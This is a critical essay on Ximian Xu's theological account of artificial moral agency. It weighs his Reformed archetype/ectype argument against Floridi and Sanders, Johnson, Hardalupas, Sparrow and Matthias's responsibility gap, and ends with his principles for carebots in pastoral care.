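# Ximian Xu's "A Theological Account of Artificial Moral Agency"

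## Which theories of machine moral agency does Xu answer, and what does he find wrong with them?

*A Theological Account of Artificial Moral Agency* (*Studies in Christian Ethics*, volume 36, number 3, 2023, pages 642–659) is an article by the Reformed theologian Ximian Xu on whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems can be moral agents. A moral agent is a being, such as an ordinary adult, that can act on moral demands and be expected to meet at least some of them. A computer system that people regard as a moral agent is called an "artificial moral agent". Xu concludes that such systems have a partial moral agency, which they derive from the humans who make them. He rejects both the view that they belong in the same class as human moral agents and the view that they have no moral agency at all.

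Xu, who goes by Simeon, earned an engineering degree in China and a master's in trade law in Australia before he began studying theology at Edinburgh in 2013, according to the University of Edinburgh's profile *Dr Ximian Xu*. His 2020 Edinburgh doctorate was on Herman Bavinck (1854–1921), a Dutch theologian in the Reformed tradition, the branch of Protestantism rooted in the teaching of John Calvin. In 2021 he began a fellowship in the theology and ethics of AI. He has been a senior research associate at Cambridge since January 2025, according to the International Society for Science and Religion's *Dr. Ximian Simeon Xu*. He first presented the argument in talks, including a "Reformed appraisal" of artificial moral agency at a Christian ethics conference in September 2022.

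Xu takes his starting definition from Vinit Haksar's entry on moral agents in the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. Haksar observes that young children and animals are not moral agents merely because they act, since a moral agent must be able to conform to at least some of morality's demands. Xu draws three elements from this: others expect something of the agent, the agent is responsible for meeting the demand, and the agent has the capability to meet it. A moral agent need not be able to meet every moral demand. Xu admits that the definition is vague, and he thinks this vagueness has allowed people to stretch the term to machines.

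Xu leaves aside the dispute over machine consciousness, in which some philosophers reject artificial moral agents because machines lack human-level consciousness and others defend them because machines might one day acquire it. He also sets aside artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, which he called fictional in 2023, and considers only systems that people design to have human-like, though not human-level, capacities. That leaves theories that base moral agency on something other than consciousness.

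### Moral agency without minds

The most influential of these came from Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, then both at Oxford. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, wanted a concept of moral agent that would cover people, companies and software alike. Older accounts, they complained, admit only individual human beings, or groups that one can break down into individual human beings. Their own account is functionalist, which means that it decides whether something is a moral agent by what it does, and not by what it is made of or what it experiences. (The label is not Xu's.)

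They build it with a method from computer science. A variable is a symbol for something unknown or changeable, and a typed variable may hold only one declared kind of data, such as a temperature. An observable is a typed variable together with a statement of which feature of the real thing it represents. A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables, in other words the features someone has chosen to use in describing a system.

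Floridi and Sanders picture three people discussing what is probably a car. Anne, a collector, mentions the anti-theft device and the single previous owner. Ben, who tinkers, mentions the replacement engine and the worn leather. Carole, an economist, mentions the fuel consumption and the market value. Each describes the car at a different level of abstraction and so arrives at a different model, none of them false. One level is higher, or more abstract, than another if it leaves out observables that the other includes.

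What level suits agents? Describe a person merely as a system that produces an effect on its surroundings, and nothing separates the person from an earthquake. That level is too high. Floridi and Sanders therefore add three criteria:

- Interactivity: the agent and its environment can act on each other.
- Autonomy: the agent can change its own state without a direct stimulus.
- Adaptability: the agent's interactions can change the rules by which it changes state, so that it appears to learn from experience.

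Whether a thing satisfies them depends on what the observer can see. Their best illustration is Menace, a machine that Donald Michie built out of matchboxes and beads to play noughts and crosses. It has a box for each of some 300 positions, and each box holds coloured beads that stand for the possible moves. To move, the operator opens the box for the current position and draws a bead at random. After a loss, the operator removes a bead for each move Menace made. A draw doubles the beads for those moves and a win quadruples them. After enough games Menace no longer loses. At three levels of abstraction it comes out like this:

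| What the observer sees | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptive | An agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single game | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A long run of games and results | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The run of games, plus the boxes, beads and written rules | Yes | Yes | No | No |

To someone who watches only the results, the player's way of choosing moves seems to change with experience. But anyone who can also count the beads sees the same fixed procedure applied to a changing store of beads, so the player no longer appears to learn.

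Floridi and Sanders then call an action morally qualifiable if it can cause moral good or evil, and they count any agent capable of such action as a moral agent. They imagine an observer watching two carers, H and W, through a camera in a hospital. Both respond to the patient, make flexible decisions and revise their procedures in light of past treatments. H kills the patient and W cures her. One carer is human and the other artificial, but the observer cannot tell which is which at this level of abstraction. Floridi and Sanders argue that anyone who accepts the human as a moral agent must also accept the artificial carer as one.

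They anticipate the objection that the machine has no intentions, and answer that an observer has no guaranteed access to anyone's inner states and so should judge by what is observable. They answer the objection that the machine is not free by saying that it could have acted differently, which they think is all the freedom the argument requires. They concede real strength only to the objection that nobody can hold a machine responsible.

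### How far Xu's objections reach

Xu credits Floridi and Sanders with seeing that artefacts matter morally. His first objection is that they computerise morality. He argues that by borrowing their method from computer science, they implicitly equate the essence of morality with information processing and assume that observable conduct reveals moral nature the way measurements reveal a physical system. In his view, moral life is more complex than that, and the rules behind the conduct may change over time.

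This criticism has some merit. Floridi and Sanders do suggest treating morality as a threshold on observables. An email filter, for instance, would count as morally good as long as the share of messages it misfiles stays below an agreed percentage. That seems to capture little of ethics. But people use ethical judgement to set the percentage, and Floridi and Sanders expect thresholds for human agents to be only partly quantifiable. They can model one aspect of morality without claiming that morality consists of nothing else, and Xu quotes no passage in which they make that claim.

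Xu's second, better objection is that Floridi and Sanders let a single level of abstraction dominate and use words like "autonomy" as if they meant the same thing for machines and people. A design process lies behind a machine-learning system's apparent autonomy. Xu cites the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who pointed out in 2020 that automating part of the design process does not leave a system undesigned. People still make decisions that could be written down, including which algorithm and training data to use, when the system has learned enough for release, how to test for that, and whether to go on testing if it continues to learn in use.

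Xu's other support comes from Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), who distinguish the user's level of abstraction from the designer's in *The Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*. They describe an agent's behaviour as governed by a table that the agent can modify fully, partly or not at all. If the agent can't modify its table, a user may still take it for a moral agent, but the designer, who can see the table, will not, and is fully responsible for what the agent does. Xu reports them as holding that artefacts never have moral agency at the designer's level, but in their stated result they deny it only to agents with unmodifiable tables. For agents that rewrite their own programming, they ask whether the designer is still responsible, and a designer can be responsible for something that is also an agent.

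Floridi and Sanders themselves concede that Menace is not an agent from the designer's view, which is the last row of the Menace table. They prefer the user's view for modern software because users generally cannot inspect the code. They also deny that all levels are equally good, and they defended the method in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (2004). Still, users' inability to inspect the code is a strange basis for moral status. If it were the only basis, a company could remove its program's moral agency by publishing the source code. Xu does not put the point this way, but this is where his objection has the most force.

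Xu goes too far, though, when he says that Floridi and Sanders's method rests on the conviction that artificial and human moral agents are equal. Floridi and Sanders separate accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for a good or evil outcome if it is the source of that outcome. It is also responsible, and so open to praise or blame, only if it has the right intentional states. They think it would be ridiculous to scold software. In their view, a search-and-rescue dog that finds a missing person is a moral agent, even though the search is a game to the dog. Oedipus, who killed his father despite trying not to, is accountable but not responsible. They propose repairing, isolating or deleting a harmful program, and they do not regard this as punishment in the human sense.

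Floridi and Sanders group humans and machines together as sources of good and evil, but separate them as bearers of responsibility. Xu's complaint about "homogenisation" applies only to the first grouping. Part of the disagreement is also about what "moral agent" means. Xu includes responsibility in the definition, and by that definition Floridi and Sanders's machines would hardly qualify.

### Machines as parts of human action

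Xu is more sympathetic to the view of Deborah Johnson, who writes on the ethics of computing. Johnson (2006), in *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents*, thinks the debate has pushed people into saying either that computers are moral agents or that morality does not apply to them. She rejects both positions, as Xu does later.

Johnson tests computers against what she takes to be the standard account of action, which has five conditions: the agent has an internal mental state, made up of beliefs, desires and an "intending to act"; an outward, bodily event occurs; the internal state causes that event; the event has an effect in the world; and the effect falls on someone or something that it can harm or help. Computers meet the last four. For example, a program's internal states cause a signal, which may turn off a life-support machine. But she argues that computers fail the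 first condition, because even if someone could construe them as having mental states, they would have no intendings to act, which arise from freedom. Freedom in this sense explains how two agents with the same beliefs and desires can behave differently.

Johnson does think computers have intentionality, because their designers built them to behave in certain ways when they receive certain input. Once someone switches it on, a computer behaves from necessity, as a falling rock does, but people made it and put it to work on purpose. She therefore calls it a moral entity, an artefact that belongs to the moral world through human action without being a moral agent itself. When someone acts with a computer, the designer, the computer and the user all contribute, and Johnson wants moral evaluation to cover all three.

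A comparison in *Un-making Artificial Moral Agents* (Johnson and Miller, 2008) illustrates the contrast with Floridi and Sanders. Someone arrives at a door with a large, heavy package, and either a person or an electronic lock with an electric eye opens it. The function is the same in both cases, but the person acts voluntarily, and the act has a social meaning that the lock's mechanical operation lacks. A level of abstraction that includes only the opening of the door leaves out this difference.

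Johnson had already argued that a level of abstraction is irrelevant to moral agency if it separates a machine's behaviour from the people who design and use it, because computer systems have meaning only within human practices. This is a reason to rule out such a level, and Xu's own objection never quite provides one. But it will not persuade Floridi and Sanders, who doubt that social meaning has anything to do with agency.

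In *Computers as Surrogate Agents* (2009), Johnson and the philosopher Thomas Powers compare a computer's role to that of a human surrogate agent, someone who acts on another person's behalf and in their interests, as a lawyer does for a client. Unlike the lawyer, who keeps her own point of view outside the job, the computer has no self or interests and pursues only those of its users. Xu infers that humans must always bear responsibility for what their artificial surrogates do.

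Xu accepts much of this, including that morality resists modelling and that artefacts are not morally neutral, since designers put values into them. But he has two objections to Johnson's claim that artefacts remain conceptually tethered to human agents. First, he says she does not explain in what metaphysical sense they are tethered, so the distinction between human and artificial agents lacks a foundation. Second, the word "surrogate" suggests that people and their machines are connected only by use. Xu calls this connection "utilitarian", meaning that it serves a purpose, not that it involves the ethical theory. He thinks such an account hides the resemblance between what a human being is and what an artificial agent is.

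Xu's first complaint is a little hard on Johnson. She says that an artefact exists and has meaning only through human intentions, knowledge and social practice, which is a claim about its being as well as its usefulness. She does not say that the artefact resembles its maker, but her account of who contributes to an action works without that claim. Xu wants the resemblance because he thinks that ethics depends on ontology, the study of what things are, and that one must say what AI is before saying how people should treat it. A reader who does not share that conviction may find nothing missing in Johnson. Xu describes this resemblance with the Reformed pair "archetype" and "ectype", an original and the copy that reflects it.

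### Why "partial"

For the name of his own position Xu turns to Mahi Hardalupas, who proposed in 2018 that moral agency can be partial. As Xu reports them, she sets four conditions for full moral agency:

1. Moral rules apply to the agent's actions, so that others can evaluate them.
2. The agent acts according to moral rules.
3. The agent could follow different rules.
4. The agent has moral motivators: it believes that the action is moral, or that the rules it follows are.

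On her account, present machines meet some of these conditions, in particular the first three. They are only partial moral agents because they do not believe that anything is moral. "Partial" must mean that they lack some conditions of agency, not that they fail to meet some demands, because on Haksar's definition even a full moral agent may fall short of some demands.

Xu has reservations about Hardalupas's account because she does not develop the four conditions or discuss whether people could someday build a machine that satisfies them all. He also suspects that a list so full of rules might lead to a rule-based morality, and so back to the computerisation he objects to in Floridi and Sanders. He still adopts the term "partial" because it presents the machine's agency as part of human moral agency, whereas "surrogate" suggests a stand-in at some distance. The term also makes clear, he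 writes, that artificial moral agents "can never escape moral responsibility".

The second reason is puzzling, because elsewhere in the article Xu insists that human agents are always the ones responsible. The first reason changes the meaning of "partial". Hardalupas calls an agent partial when it meets some of the conditions on a list, whereas Xu also means that its agency is part of somebody else's. A machine could be partial in either sense without being partial in the other. For example, one that acquired moral beliefs would meet all of her conditions but would still owe its existence to its makers. Xu takes the word from Hardalupas, but he has to use his theology to justify what he means by it.

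### The secular debate in 2025 and 2026

Floridi kept to his distinction in a solo restatement of the argument, reissued in 2021, where he again described artificial agents as accountable but neither cognitively intelligent nor morally responsible. In *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory*, Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026) examine the theory against the standard account of moral agency.

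Other recent writers keep the functionalist approach but set stricter requirements. In *Artificial Moral Agency*, a doctoral thesis at Leeds, Gudmunsen (2023) requires a moral agent to have intentional states, respond to moral reasons and be autonomous, but not to be conscious. He argues that no artificial system yet qualifies, and that systems people design generally lack the autonomy that responsibility requires. He allows that some kinds of design may avoid this problem, but thinks the most promising path is to let artificial agents evolve. Xu and Bryson also emphasize design, but they use it to show that there are human beings behind the machine. Gudmunsen tries to show what the machine itself lacks because it was designed, which is harder to establish but more relevant to whether the machine is an agent.

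The fullest recent treatment is *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler's Oxford doctoral thesis of January 2025. Semler (2025) argues that AI systems could in principle be moral agents but that existing ones are not. Like Gudmunsen, she does not require consciousness. She distinguishes two types of moral agent. A deontic moral agent's actions can be morally wrong. A responsible moral agent is also a proper subject of responsibility, and only this type is a moral agent in the full sense. The division recalls Floridi and Sanders on accountability and responsibility, but Semler's requirements are stricter, since even a deontic moral agent must be capable of intentional action and so must have mental states.

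Semler looks at large language models and at systems trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward. She considers two theories of mental states. On one, a system has beliefs and desires if interpreting it that way makes good sense of its behaviour. On the other, it needs internal representations of the right kind. She argues that existing systems fail on both theories and so are not agents of any sort that matters for morality. They also lack moral understanding and do not respond to moral reasons. She concludes that handing a moral decision to such a system is wrong even when its output is reliable, because what should have been a moral action becomes mere behaviour.

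None of Xu's objections to Floridi and Sanders applies to a view like Semler's, because she does not let the user's view of a system settle its status or put today's machines in a class with people. Her verdict is harsher than Xu's, since he grants partial moral agency to systems that she thinks do not act at all. He bases that agency on where the systems come from, while she considers what they can do.

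## How does Xu get from Reformed theology to partial moral agency for AI?

Xu takes the terms "archetype" (original) and "ectype" (copy) from Reformed theologians. They first used the pair to explain how creatures can know anything true about an infinite God, and later to explain the *imago Dei*, the Christian doctrine that human beings are the image of God. Xu extends it to AI, reasoning that if human beings are the ectype of God, then the machines they model on themselves are an ectype of humanity.

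### From the knowledge of God to the image of God

According to Xu, the first Protestant to distinguish archetypal from ectypal theology was Franciscus Junius (1545–1602), who studied at Geneva in Calvin's last years. In *A Treatise on True Theology* (1594), Junius defines theology as wisdom about divine matters. Archetypal theology is God's own wisdom, which is uncreated, infinite and impossible to share. Ectypal theology is the wisdom that God models on his own and gives to creatures according to their capacity. Christ, in his human nature, has as much of it as any creature could have. Angels and the saints in heaven have it by sight, and people on earth have it by revelation.

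Some details of Junius's treatise that Xu does not discuss are relevant to how he uses it. Junius denies that the two theologies belong to a common genus. He says they share a name only by analogy, as when people call a painted figure a "person". He also says that the theology of creatures is always partial, except in Christ, and that only God can produce it.

*Archetypal and ectypal* (2025), an article that supplements Xu's work on a Chinese Reformed theology, still uses the archetypal-ectypal distinction for its original purpose, to argue that Dutch and Chinese theologies can both express the one true theology.

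Francis Turretin (1623–1687) was among the few theologians of his period who applied the distinction to human nature. In his *Institutes of Elenctic Theology*, "image" can mean either the pattern in God after which he made human beings or the likeness found in them. People are made in God's image in the first sense and are his image in the second. Xu says that Turretin does not explain what this implies about the being of humans. In the next paragraph of the *Institutes*, reproduced on the Reformed website Heidelblog (2024), Turretin does say that human beings have no share in God's essence and that only the Son is God's image by nature. When the New Testament calls believers "partakers of the divine nature", he takes this to mean that the Spirit produces effects in them that are analogous to God's perfections, so they can resemble God without having the same nature.

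Herman Bavinck, the subject of Xu's doctorate, went further. In his *Reformed Dogmatics* (quoted in Reformed Forum's *Bavinck on the Image of God*), he insists that a human being does not have the image of God but is that image, body included. Whitney (2024), in *The body and the image of God in Bavinck*, shows that including the body was a minority view among earlier Reformed theologians. Turretin thought that the image shone in the body only as an effect of its presence in the soul. For Bavinck, even thinking and willing depend on the body. He calls God the archetype and the human being the ectype, a copy that corresponds to the original "in all parts".

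Bavinck also contrasts God, who simply is, with creatures, who become. Since Bavinck locates the image mainly in the spiritual and moral quality of human nature, Xu concludes that human beings must go on becoming moral throughout their lives. Bavinck held that God made human beings upright rather than morally neutral, that they lost this uprightness in the fall, and that Christ restores it. Cornelis Venema, in Reformed Fellowship's *Bavinck the Dogmatician Human Nature*, reports that Bavinck rejected the view, which he traced to Pelagius and the Socinians, that God made rational but morally indifferent beings who would earn a likeness to him by obedience. Knox, in *Bavinck on The Image of God and Creation*, quotes a passage that describes the goal as "a holy humanity". In *Reformed Ethics*, Bavinck holds both that the image belongs to the essence of humanity and that people must image God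 to be fully human.

### Making things as God's copy

Xu reasons that a being that resembles God in all parts should also resemble him in creating things. He borrows a phrase from the theologian Philip Hefner, who called the human being God's "created co-creator" in *The Human Factor* (1993). Hefner's co-creator acts freely to bring about the future that is most wholesome for the nature it came from. Xu notes the criticism that the phrase blurs the line between God and creatures, but replies that Hefner expressly denies they are equal.

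Xu draws the line himself with the traditional doctrine of creation. God creates out of nothing, whereas human beings can only make things out of what God has already created. From this contrast, and from the idea that human making imitates God's, Xu constructs two syllogisms. In paraphrase, one of them runs:

1. Human moral agency results from God's creation.
2. The moral agency of artefacts results from human creative work.
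3. Therefore artificial moral agency differs from human moral agency, because divine and human creative work are essentially different.

Xu aims this at Floridi and Sanders.

The other syllogism connects what he has just separated:

1. The human being is the ectype of God and so imitates God's creation.
2. When God creates, he also passes morality on to the human being as his ectype.
3. Therefore, when human beings create computational artefacts, they pass morality on to them.

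"Passing on" stands here for Xu's word "mediation". He thinks it describes a more dynamic connection than Johnson's "tether" between artefacts and people.

### Does a different maker mean a different kind of agency?

In the argument from different makers, Xu assumes that artefacts have moral agency, since the second premise is a claim about where that agency comes from. Johnson would deny this premise, and Semler would deny it for every existing system. Xu could instead claim only that if artefacts have moral agency, it comes from human work. The argument would then show what kind of moral agency they have, if any, but the case for their having any would rest on the other syllogism.

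Xu's argument also has a gap before its conclusion. It needs the further premise that different ways of making something produce different kinds of result, which is often false. A chemist can make vitamin C identical to the vitamin C in an orange. A theologian who believes God created the orange has no reason to think the chemist's vitamin C is a different substance, or a partial one.

Xu could reply that for some kinds of thing, origin is part of what the thing is. A perfect forgery of a banknote has every physical feature of a real one but isn't money, because the central bank didn't issue it. Similarly, a Reformed theologian could say that to be a moral agent is to stand under a calling from God, and that a machine that matched a human being in every capacity would still lack that relation.

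This would be a coherent position, but Xu does not begin from it. He adopts Haksar's definition, which does not mention the agent's origin. Someone who accepts that definition without a prior commitment to the theology can agree that machines and people have different origins and still ask what machines can do.

Even with the missing premise supplied, it follows only that the two agencies differ, not that the artificial one is smaller or incomplete. Xu needs another basis for calling it "partial."

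### Does passing on values create an agent?

Xu derives three features of artificial moral agency from the two syllogisms. The first is that AI is an ectype of humanity, and so an extension of human morality. The third concerns humans' continuing responsibility.

His evidence for the resemblance comes partly from Anne Foerst's *God in the Machine* (2005). Foerst observes that researchers who want to build something intelligent need a familiar model of intelligence, and that the obvious choice is themselves. Their picture of themselves then shapes what they build, and technical success reinforces that picture. Xu adds an example from the 1980s, when researchers became dissatisfied with software-only AI because it could not handle objects, sense its surroundings or move about. They turned to robots with bodies, and the human body became their most important model.

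Foerst's observation fits humanoid robots well but language models less neatly. Much of a language model's resemblance to people comes from the human writing it is trained on rather than from its developers' idea of themselves. That source of resemblance suits Xu's purpose at least as well, since a system trained on the writing of millions of people is more plausibly an ectype of humanity than one modelled on a few engineers.

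Xu also cites Hefner's description of technology as a mirror in which people can see their struggle to survive, their values and their longing for another world. Xu says the wish for artificial companions shows a lack of human ones. That may well be right, but it is a point about the people who want the companions. Technology can reflect people in this way without being any sort of agent.

The syllogism about passing morality on has the same difficulty. A speed bump embodies its planners' concern for pedestrians, and a legal code embodies the values of the people who drafted it. Neither is a moral agent, though both would be moral entities in Johnson's sense. If AI systems are more than moral entities, it must be because of something other than the values people put into them, since speed bumps and legal codes also embody people's values.

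One problem is that "passing on morality" covers two different acts. In Bavinck's theology, God made a being whose own nature was upright and who could obey or disobey him. Designers select data, set objectives and write rules, and so build some of their values into a product. The syllogism works only if the designers' act resembles God's in the relevant respect, which is the point in dispute. Imitating God doesn't guarantee that resemblance. Xu says that human beings imitate God's creation without creating from nothing, so he needs to explain why they can copy the gift of morality when they can't copy creation from nothing.

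Xu can find some help in Bavinck, who argues in another passage reproduced by Heidelblog (2024) that human knowledge of God, although finite and derived, is real and true, and not just a symbol or a product of poetic imagination. Xu could likewise argue that artificial moral agency can be real even though it is derived. This answers the objection that agency must be original to be genuine, but it does not show that a particular copy has agency. Some copies, like Junius's painted person, share little more than a name with the original.

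Xu's best reply is probably to return to Hardalupas's conditions for full moral agency. An AI system, unlike a speed bump, meets two of them, because it can follow moral rules and could have followed different ones. This would separate partial agents from mere moral entities, but the separation would then rest on what the system does, as in Floridi and Sanders's account. The theology would explain only how the system acquired the ability to do it.

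### Why is God's copy a full agent and humanity's copy a partial one?

The second feature Xu derives is that artificial moral agency is partial. He writes that because it is ectypal and limited, it extends only to particular moral issues. The problem is that human beings are ectypes too, so if being an ectype makes an agent partial, human moral agency should also be partial. Junius, after all, thought that creatures' theology was always partial outside Christ.

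Xu recognizes this problem but argues that AI cannot have full moral agency, because that would put human creation on a par with God's creation out of nothing. God could give full moral agency to humans, his ectype, but humans cannot fully pass it on to AI because their creative work is limited.

The answer improves the explanation by basing it on the maker rather than the copy. But it is unclear why a maker would need the power to create from nothing to make a full moral agent. In Genesis, God forms the first man out of dust. Parents do not create out of nothing either, and their children normally grow up to be full moral agents. Reformed theologians have usually held that God creates each soul directly, and Xu could use that doctrine to explain why children differ from robots, although the article does not. The robot's agency would then be partial because it lacks a soul, and it would not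 matter that the robot was built from existing materials.

Xu also needs to say what standard he uses for "full" agency. Human beings are very limited moral agents compared with God, but Xu calls their agency full because he measures it by a human standard. He measures AI by the same standard, which is that of its archetype, and finds its agency partial. If he judged every ectype against its archetype, human agency would be partial too. An AI system might be a full agent of the artificial kind if he instead judged each ectype by the standard of its own kind.

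One solution is to apply one list of conditions to everybody. Human beings meet all four of Hardalupas's conditions and machines meet three, so human agency is full and artificial agency is partial. Another is to use Bavinck's claim that the human ectype corresponds to God in all parts. An AI system corresponds to human beings only in some parts. For example, it may lack a living body, which Bavinck thinks is involved even in thinking and willing. Either solution would give "partial" a clear meaning, but neither shows that artificial agency must always remain partial, since the number of conditions met or parts copied could grow. To rule this out, Xu has to show that some part of human morality can't be copied.

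### Can anyone program the personal side of morality?

Xu's candidate is the personal nature of moral decisions. He takes this idea from *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021) by the philosopher Sparrow, who relies on Raimond Gaita.

Sparrow imagines a man called Adam, whose father is in a coma after a car accident. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, his father will probably die, and the father's organs could save three people. If the doctors do everything they can, his father will probably live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. Adam loves his father and cannot decide. He consults an app that very accurately reproduces the advice a panel of ethicists would give. He does what it recommends and sleeps soundly.

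Nobody would criticise Brian for using an app to work out the compound interest on a mortgage, or Charles for letting an engineer at a garage diagnose the noise in his car, yet Adam's conduct seems a caricature of moral thinking. Sparrow's explanation is that anyone with the right skills could do Brian's sum for him, whereas Adam's decision remains Adam's whoever advises him. If Adam comes to regret it, he will feel remorse for what he did, and knowing that the app was good will not comfort him. Sparrow does not treat ethics as a matter of opinion, because he thinks an agent facing a dilemma can get it wrong.

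Sparrow concludes that machines cannot have moral authority, because the weight of moral advice depends partly on the life of the person who gives it, and a machine has no such life. Sparrow also concludes that machines cannot make ethical decisions of their own, because a decision is not *for* a machine the way Adam's is for him. For a machine to make such a decision, it would have to make sense to say that guilt had blighted the machine's life or that forgiveness had transformed it.

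Xu changes the argument when he applies it to AI. He writes that computational artefacts are standardised and therefore cannot deal with varying contexts or with the different ways people react over time. Sparrow's case does not depend on this claim, and Sparrow says explicitly that it covers systems that learn from examples as well as systems that follow programmed rules. Even if Adam's app took account of every detail of his family history, Adam would still have to decide about his father himself.

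Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, tests this with a different version of the story. An AI called Hal has observed Adam for so long that it can predict most of his choices. Adam, desperate and running out of time, realises that nobody knew his father better than he did and that nobody knows him better than Hal, so he asks Hal what to do. Gogoshin thinks that this Adam does nothing wrong and remains responsible for the outcome. The example is a good objection to the idea that a machine can offer only generic advice. It is a weaker objection to Sparrow, because the decision is still Adam's and Hal may have no values of its own. Gogoshin concedes that giving good advice does not make Hal an ethical agent, but argues that Sparrow has not ruled out future agents of Hal's type. A machine might recognise what matters morally and act on it without being able to feel remorse,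 and even if its values come from outside, many of ours do too.

Xu's claim about standardisation was doubtful in 2023 and is untenable now. Developers give millions of users the same language model, but its answers vary with what each user has told it. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026, reasoning in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need judgement in cases their instructions don't cover. The specification shows what OpenAI wants from its models, which may still judge badly. But a system can be standardised in manufacture and still respond to context, so Xu cannot infer from how a system is made that it is unable to handle context.

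Xu's more modest claim, that no standard answer will settle every moral dilemma, still holds, since it is consistent with a model that adjusts its answers to the case. Sparrow's argument also still holds, since he never denied that machines could respond to circumstances. But if his argument works, it counts against even the partial moral agency that Xu grants AI. Sparrow concludes that machines can offer only a "shallow simulacrum" of ethics. He allows that a machine may pursue its goals well or badly and may pass on useful ethical theory, but he compares this to what a book can do, and nobody credits a book with partial moral agency. To defend partial moral agency for AI, Xu would have to show that acting on moral rules counts as moral agency even when nothing is at stake for the one who acts. Gogoshin is willing to consider that possibility, which Sparrow rejects.

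## Who is responsible when an AI system acts, and what follows for pastoral care?

The last feature Xu derives from his theology is that a human being is always responsible for an AI system's ethical decisions. He offers this as an answer to the problem Andreas Matthias named the "responsibility gap".

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely between alternatives. With ordinary machines, the operating manual transfers control, and with it responsibility, from the manufacturer to the operator. Even a candle has an implicit manual. Someone who burns down the house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

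Machines that keep learning after they leave the factory do not fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot pet, that can change how it walks and learns that galloping saves its battery. While galloping around the apartment, it runs into a small child and injures him. The manufacturer did not program the gallop and could not have predicted it, and the parents only switched the robot on. The responsibility gap consists of cases like this, in which a machine causes harm and no human had enough control over it to be fairly held responsible.

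More careful engineering would not remove the problem, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. A human expert also cannot always check the machine's decisions. Matthias mentions a program that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images and is meant for places that have no senior pathologist, where no expert would be available to check it.

### Does a maker's connection to a machine close the gap?

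Xu replies that an AI system, as the ectype of humanity, stays ontologically connected to its human archetype, so its agency is only partial and humans remain responsible, which closes the gap. He thinks this improves on Johnson's surrogate agency, which leaves open whether a surrogate might get out of control.

But an ectype can also get out of its maker's control, which is the problem Matthias raises. Having created the robot does not help Sony's engineers foresee its gallop, just as having given birth to a son does not give a mother control over him once he is grown. The robot's partial agency does not close the gap either, because Matthias never proposed to blame the robot. The gap exists because the robot cannot bear the responsibility and the humans lacked control, and Xu's argument addresses only the first of these conditions.

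If an archetype is always responsible for what its ectype does, as Xu's reasoning implies, then God is responsible for human sin, which Reformed theologians firmly deny. Xu could answer that human beings are full moral agents, so responsibility stops with them. Responsibility would then depend on how much agency the ectype has, not on its connection to the archetype, since that connection holds both between God and humans and between humans and AI.

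Xu could make a better case from Bryson's point about design decisions. Someone at the manufacturer decided that the robot should revise its gait in people's homes, and someone decided to sell it. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the maker of a learning elevator might be responsible for selling it without proper warning of the dangers, though he calls this a different point. He is right, because responsibility for releasing a robot is not responsibility for a particular collision. Still, responsibility for the release means that someone owes the injured child's parents an explanation and perhaps compensation. If Xu means that people who release machines they cannot fully predict must take responsibility for them in advance, he has a strong case. But that is a demand on people's conduct, which a secular engineer could accept without any theory of ectypes.

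In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard (2021) denies that there is a responsibility gap to close. He opposes both the pessimists who would halt or drastically scale back AI and the optimists who hope to bridge the gap. He regards moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. Xu cites Tigard only in a footnote, to make clear that Xu himself is not a techno-optimist, and does not discuss Tigard's thesis. Xu should have discussed it, because if Tigard is right, the gap that Xu uses theology to address does not exist.

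John Danaher, however, argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome. Sparrow's Adam, who had to decide whether doctors should keep his father alive, faced the kind of choice a person might be glad to hand over to a machine. Xu would call that an evasion, since he says people cannot escape moral responsibility by having machines make ethical decisions.

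### Which human being?

Even if some human is always responsible, Xu does not say which one. His "human moral agent" designs and uses artefacts, but the designer and the user are usually different people. A church chatbot may involve a company that trained the language model, another that built the app, a church that installed it and a member who typed the question. Xu's argument from human creative work suggests that the designers are responsible. But when he discusses pastoral care, he assigns the responsibility to ministers, most of whom will not have made the system.

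Alan Safahi, who sells AI software to churches, explains in *We Are Not Building a Chaplain* (2026) why his company refuses to offer an AI chaplain. He says a church that installed one would become responsible for "a voice it does not control". When something went wrong, the pastor would get the phone call without knowing what the software had said. This is close to Matthias's gap, except that it is already clear who would be blamed.

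Xu also says that artificial moral agents "can never escape moral responsibility", which is puzzling because he holds that humans are always responsible. The remark may be a slip, but his definition of a moral agent suggests a way to reconcile the two claims. Under that definition, an agent is responsible for *meeting* moral demands, so others may expect it to meet them. This differs from being responsible for a decision, which means having to answer for the result. A church can expect a chatbot to keep confidences and judge it a bad chatbot if it doesn't, but the people who built and installed it are the ones who owe the member an apology. Xu doesn't draw this distinction. If he did, his position would be close to that of Floridi and Sanders, who also treat software as a source of good and evil without blaming it.

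### Xu's principles for carebots

Xu applies his account to carebots, which are robots or AI systems that do some of the work of caring for people. He uses "pastoral care" to mean the care that clergy, congregations and lay people offer, from a religious perspective, to those who are suffering or in trouble. He draws a principle from each of the three features of artificial moral agency.

Since carebots extend human agency, he thinks churches should be ready to use them. For example, some believers would like their minister to send them a Bible verse every day, and a program could pick verses to suit their troubles or a frightening event such as the COVID-19 pandemic. The minister would then have more time for people who are dying. But Xu also cites the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who argued in 2011 that caring for others shapes the carer too, because people develop the virtue of reciprocity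 by practising it. Xu connects this with Paul's instruction to "weep with those who weep" and concludes that carebots cannot completely replace ministers. Vallor's argument also counts against his example, because a minister choosing a verse for a grieving widow has to think about her for a few minutes, and the program saves time by removing the need to do so.

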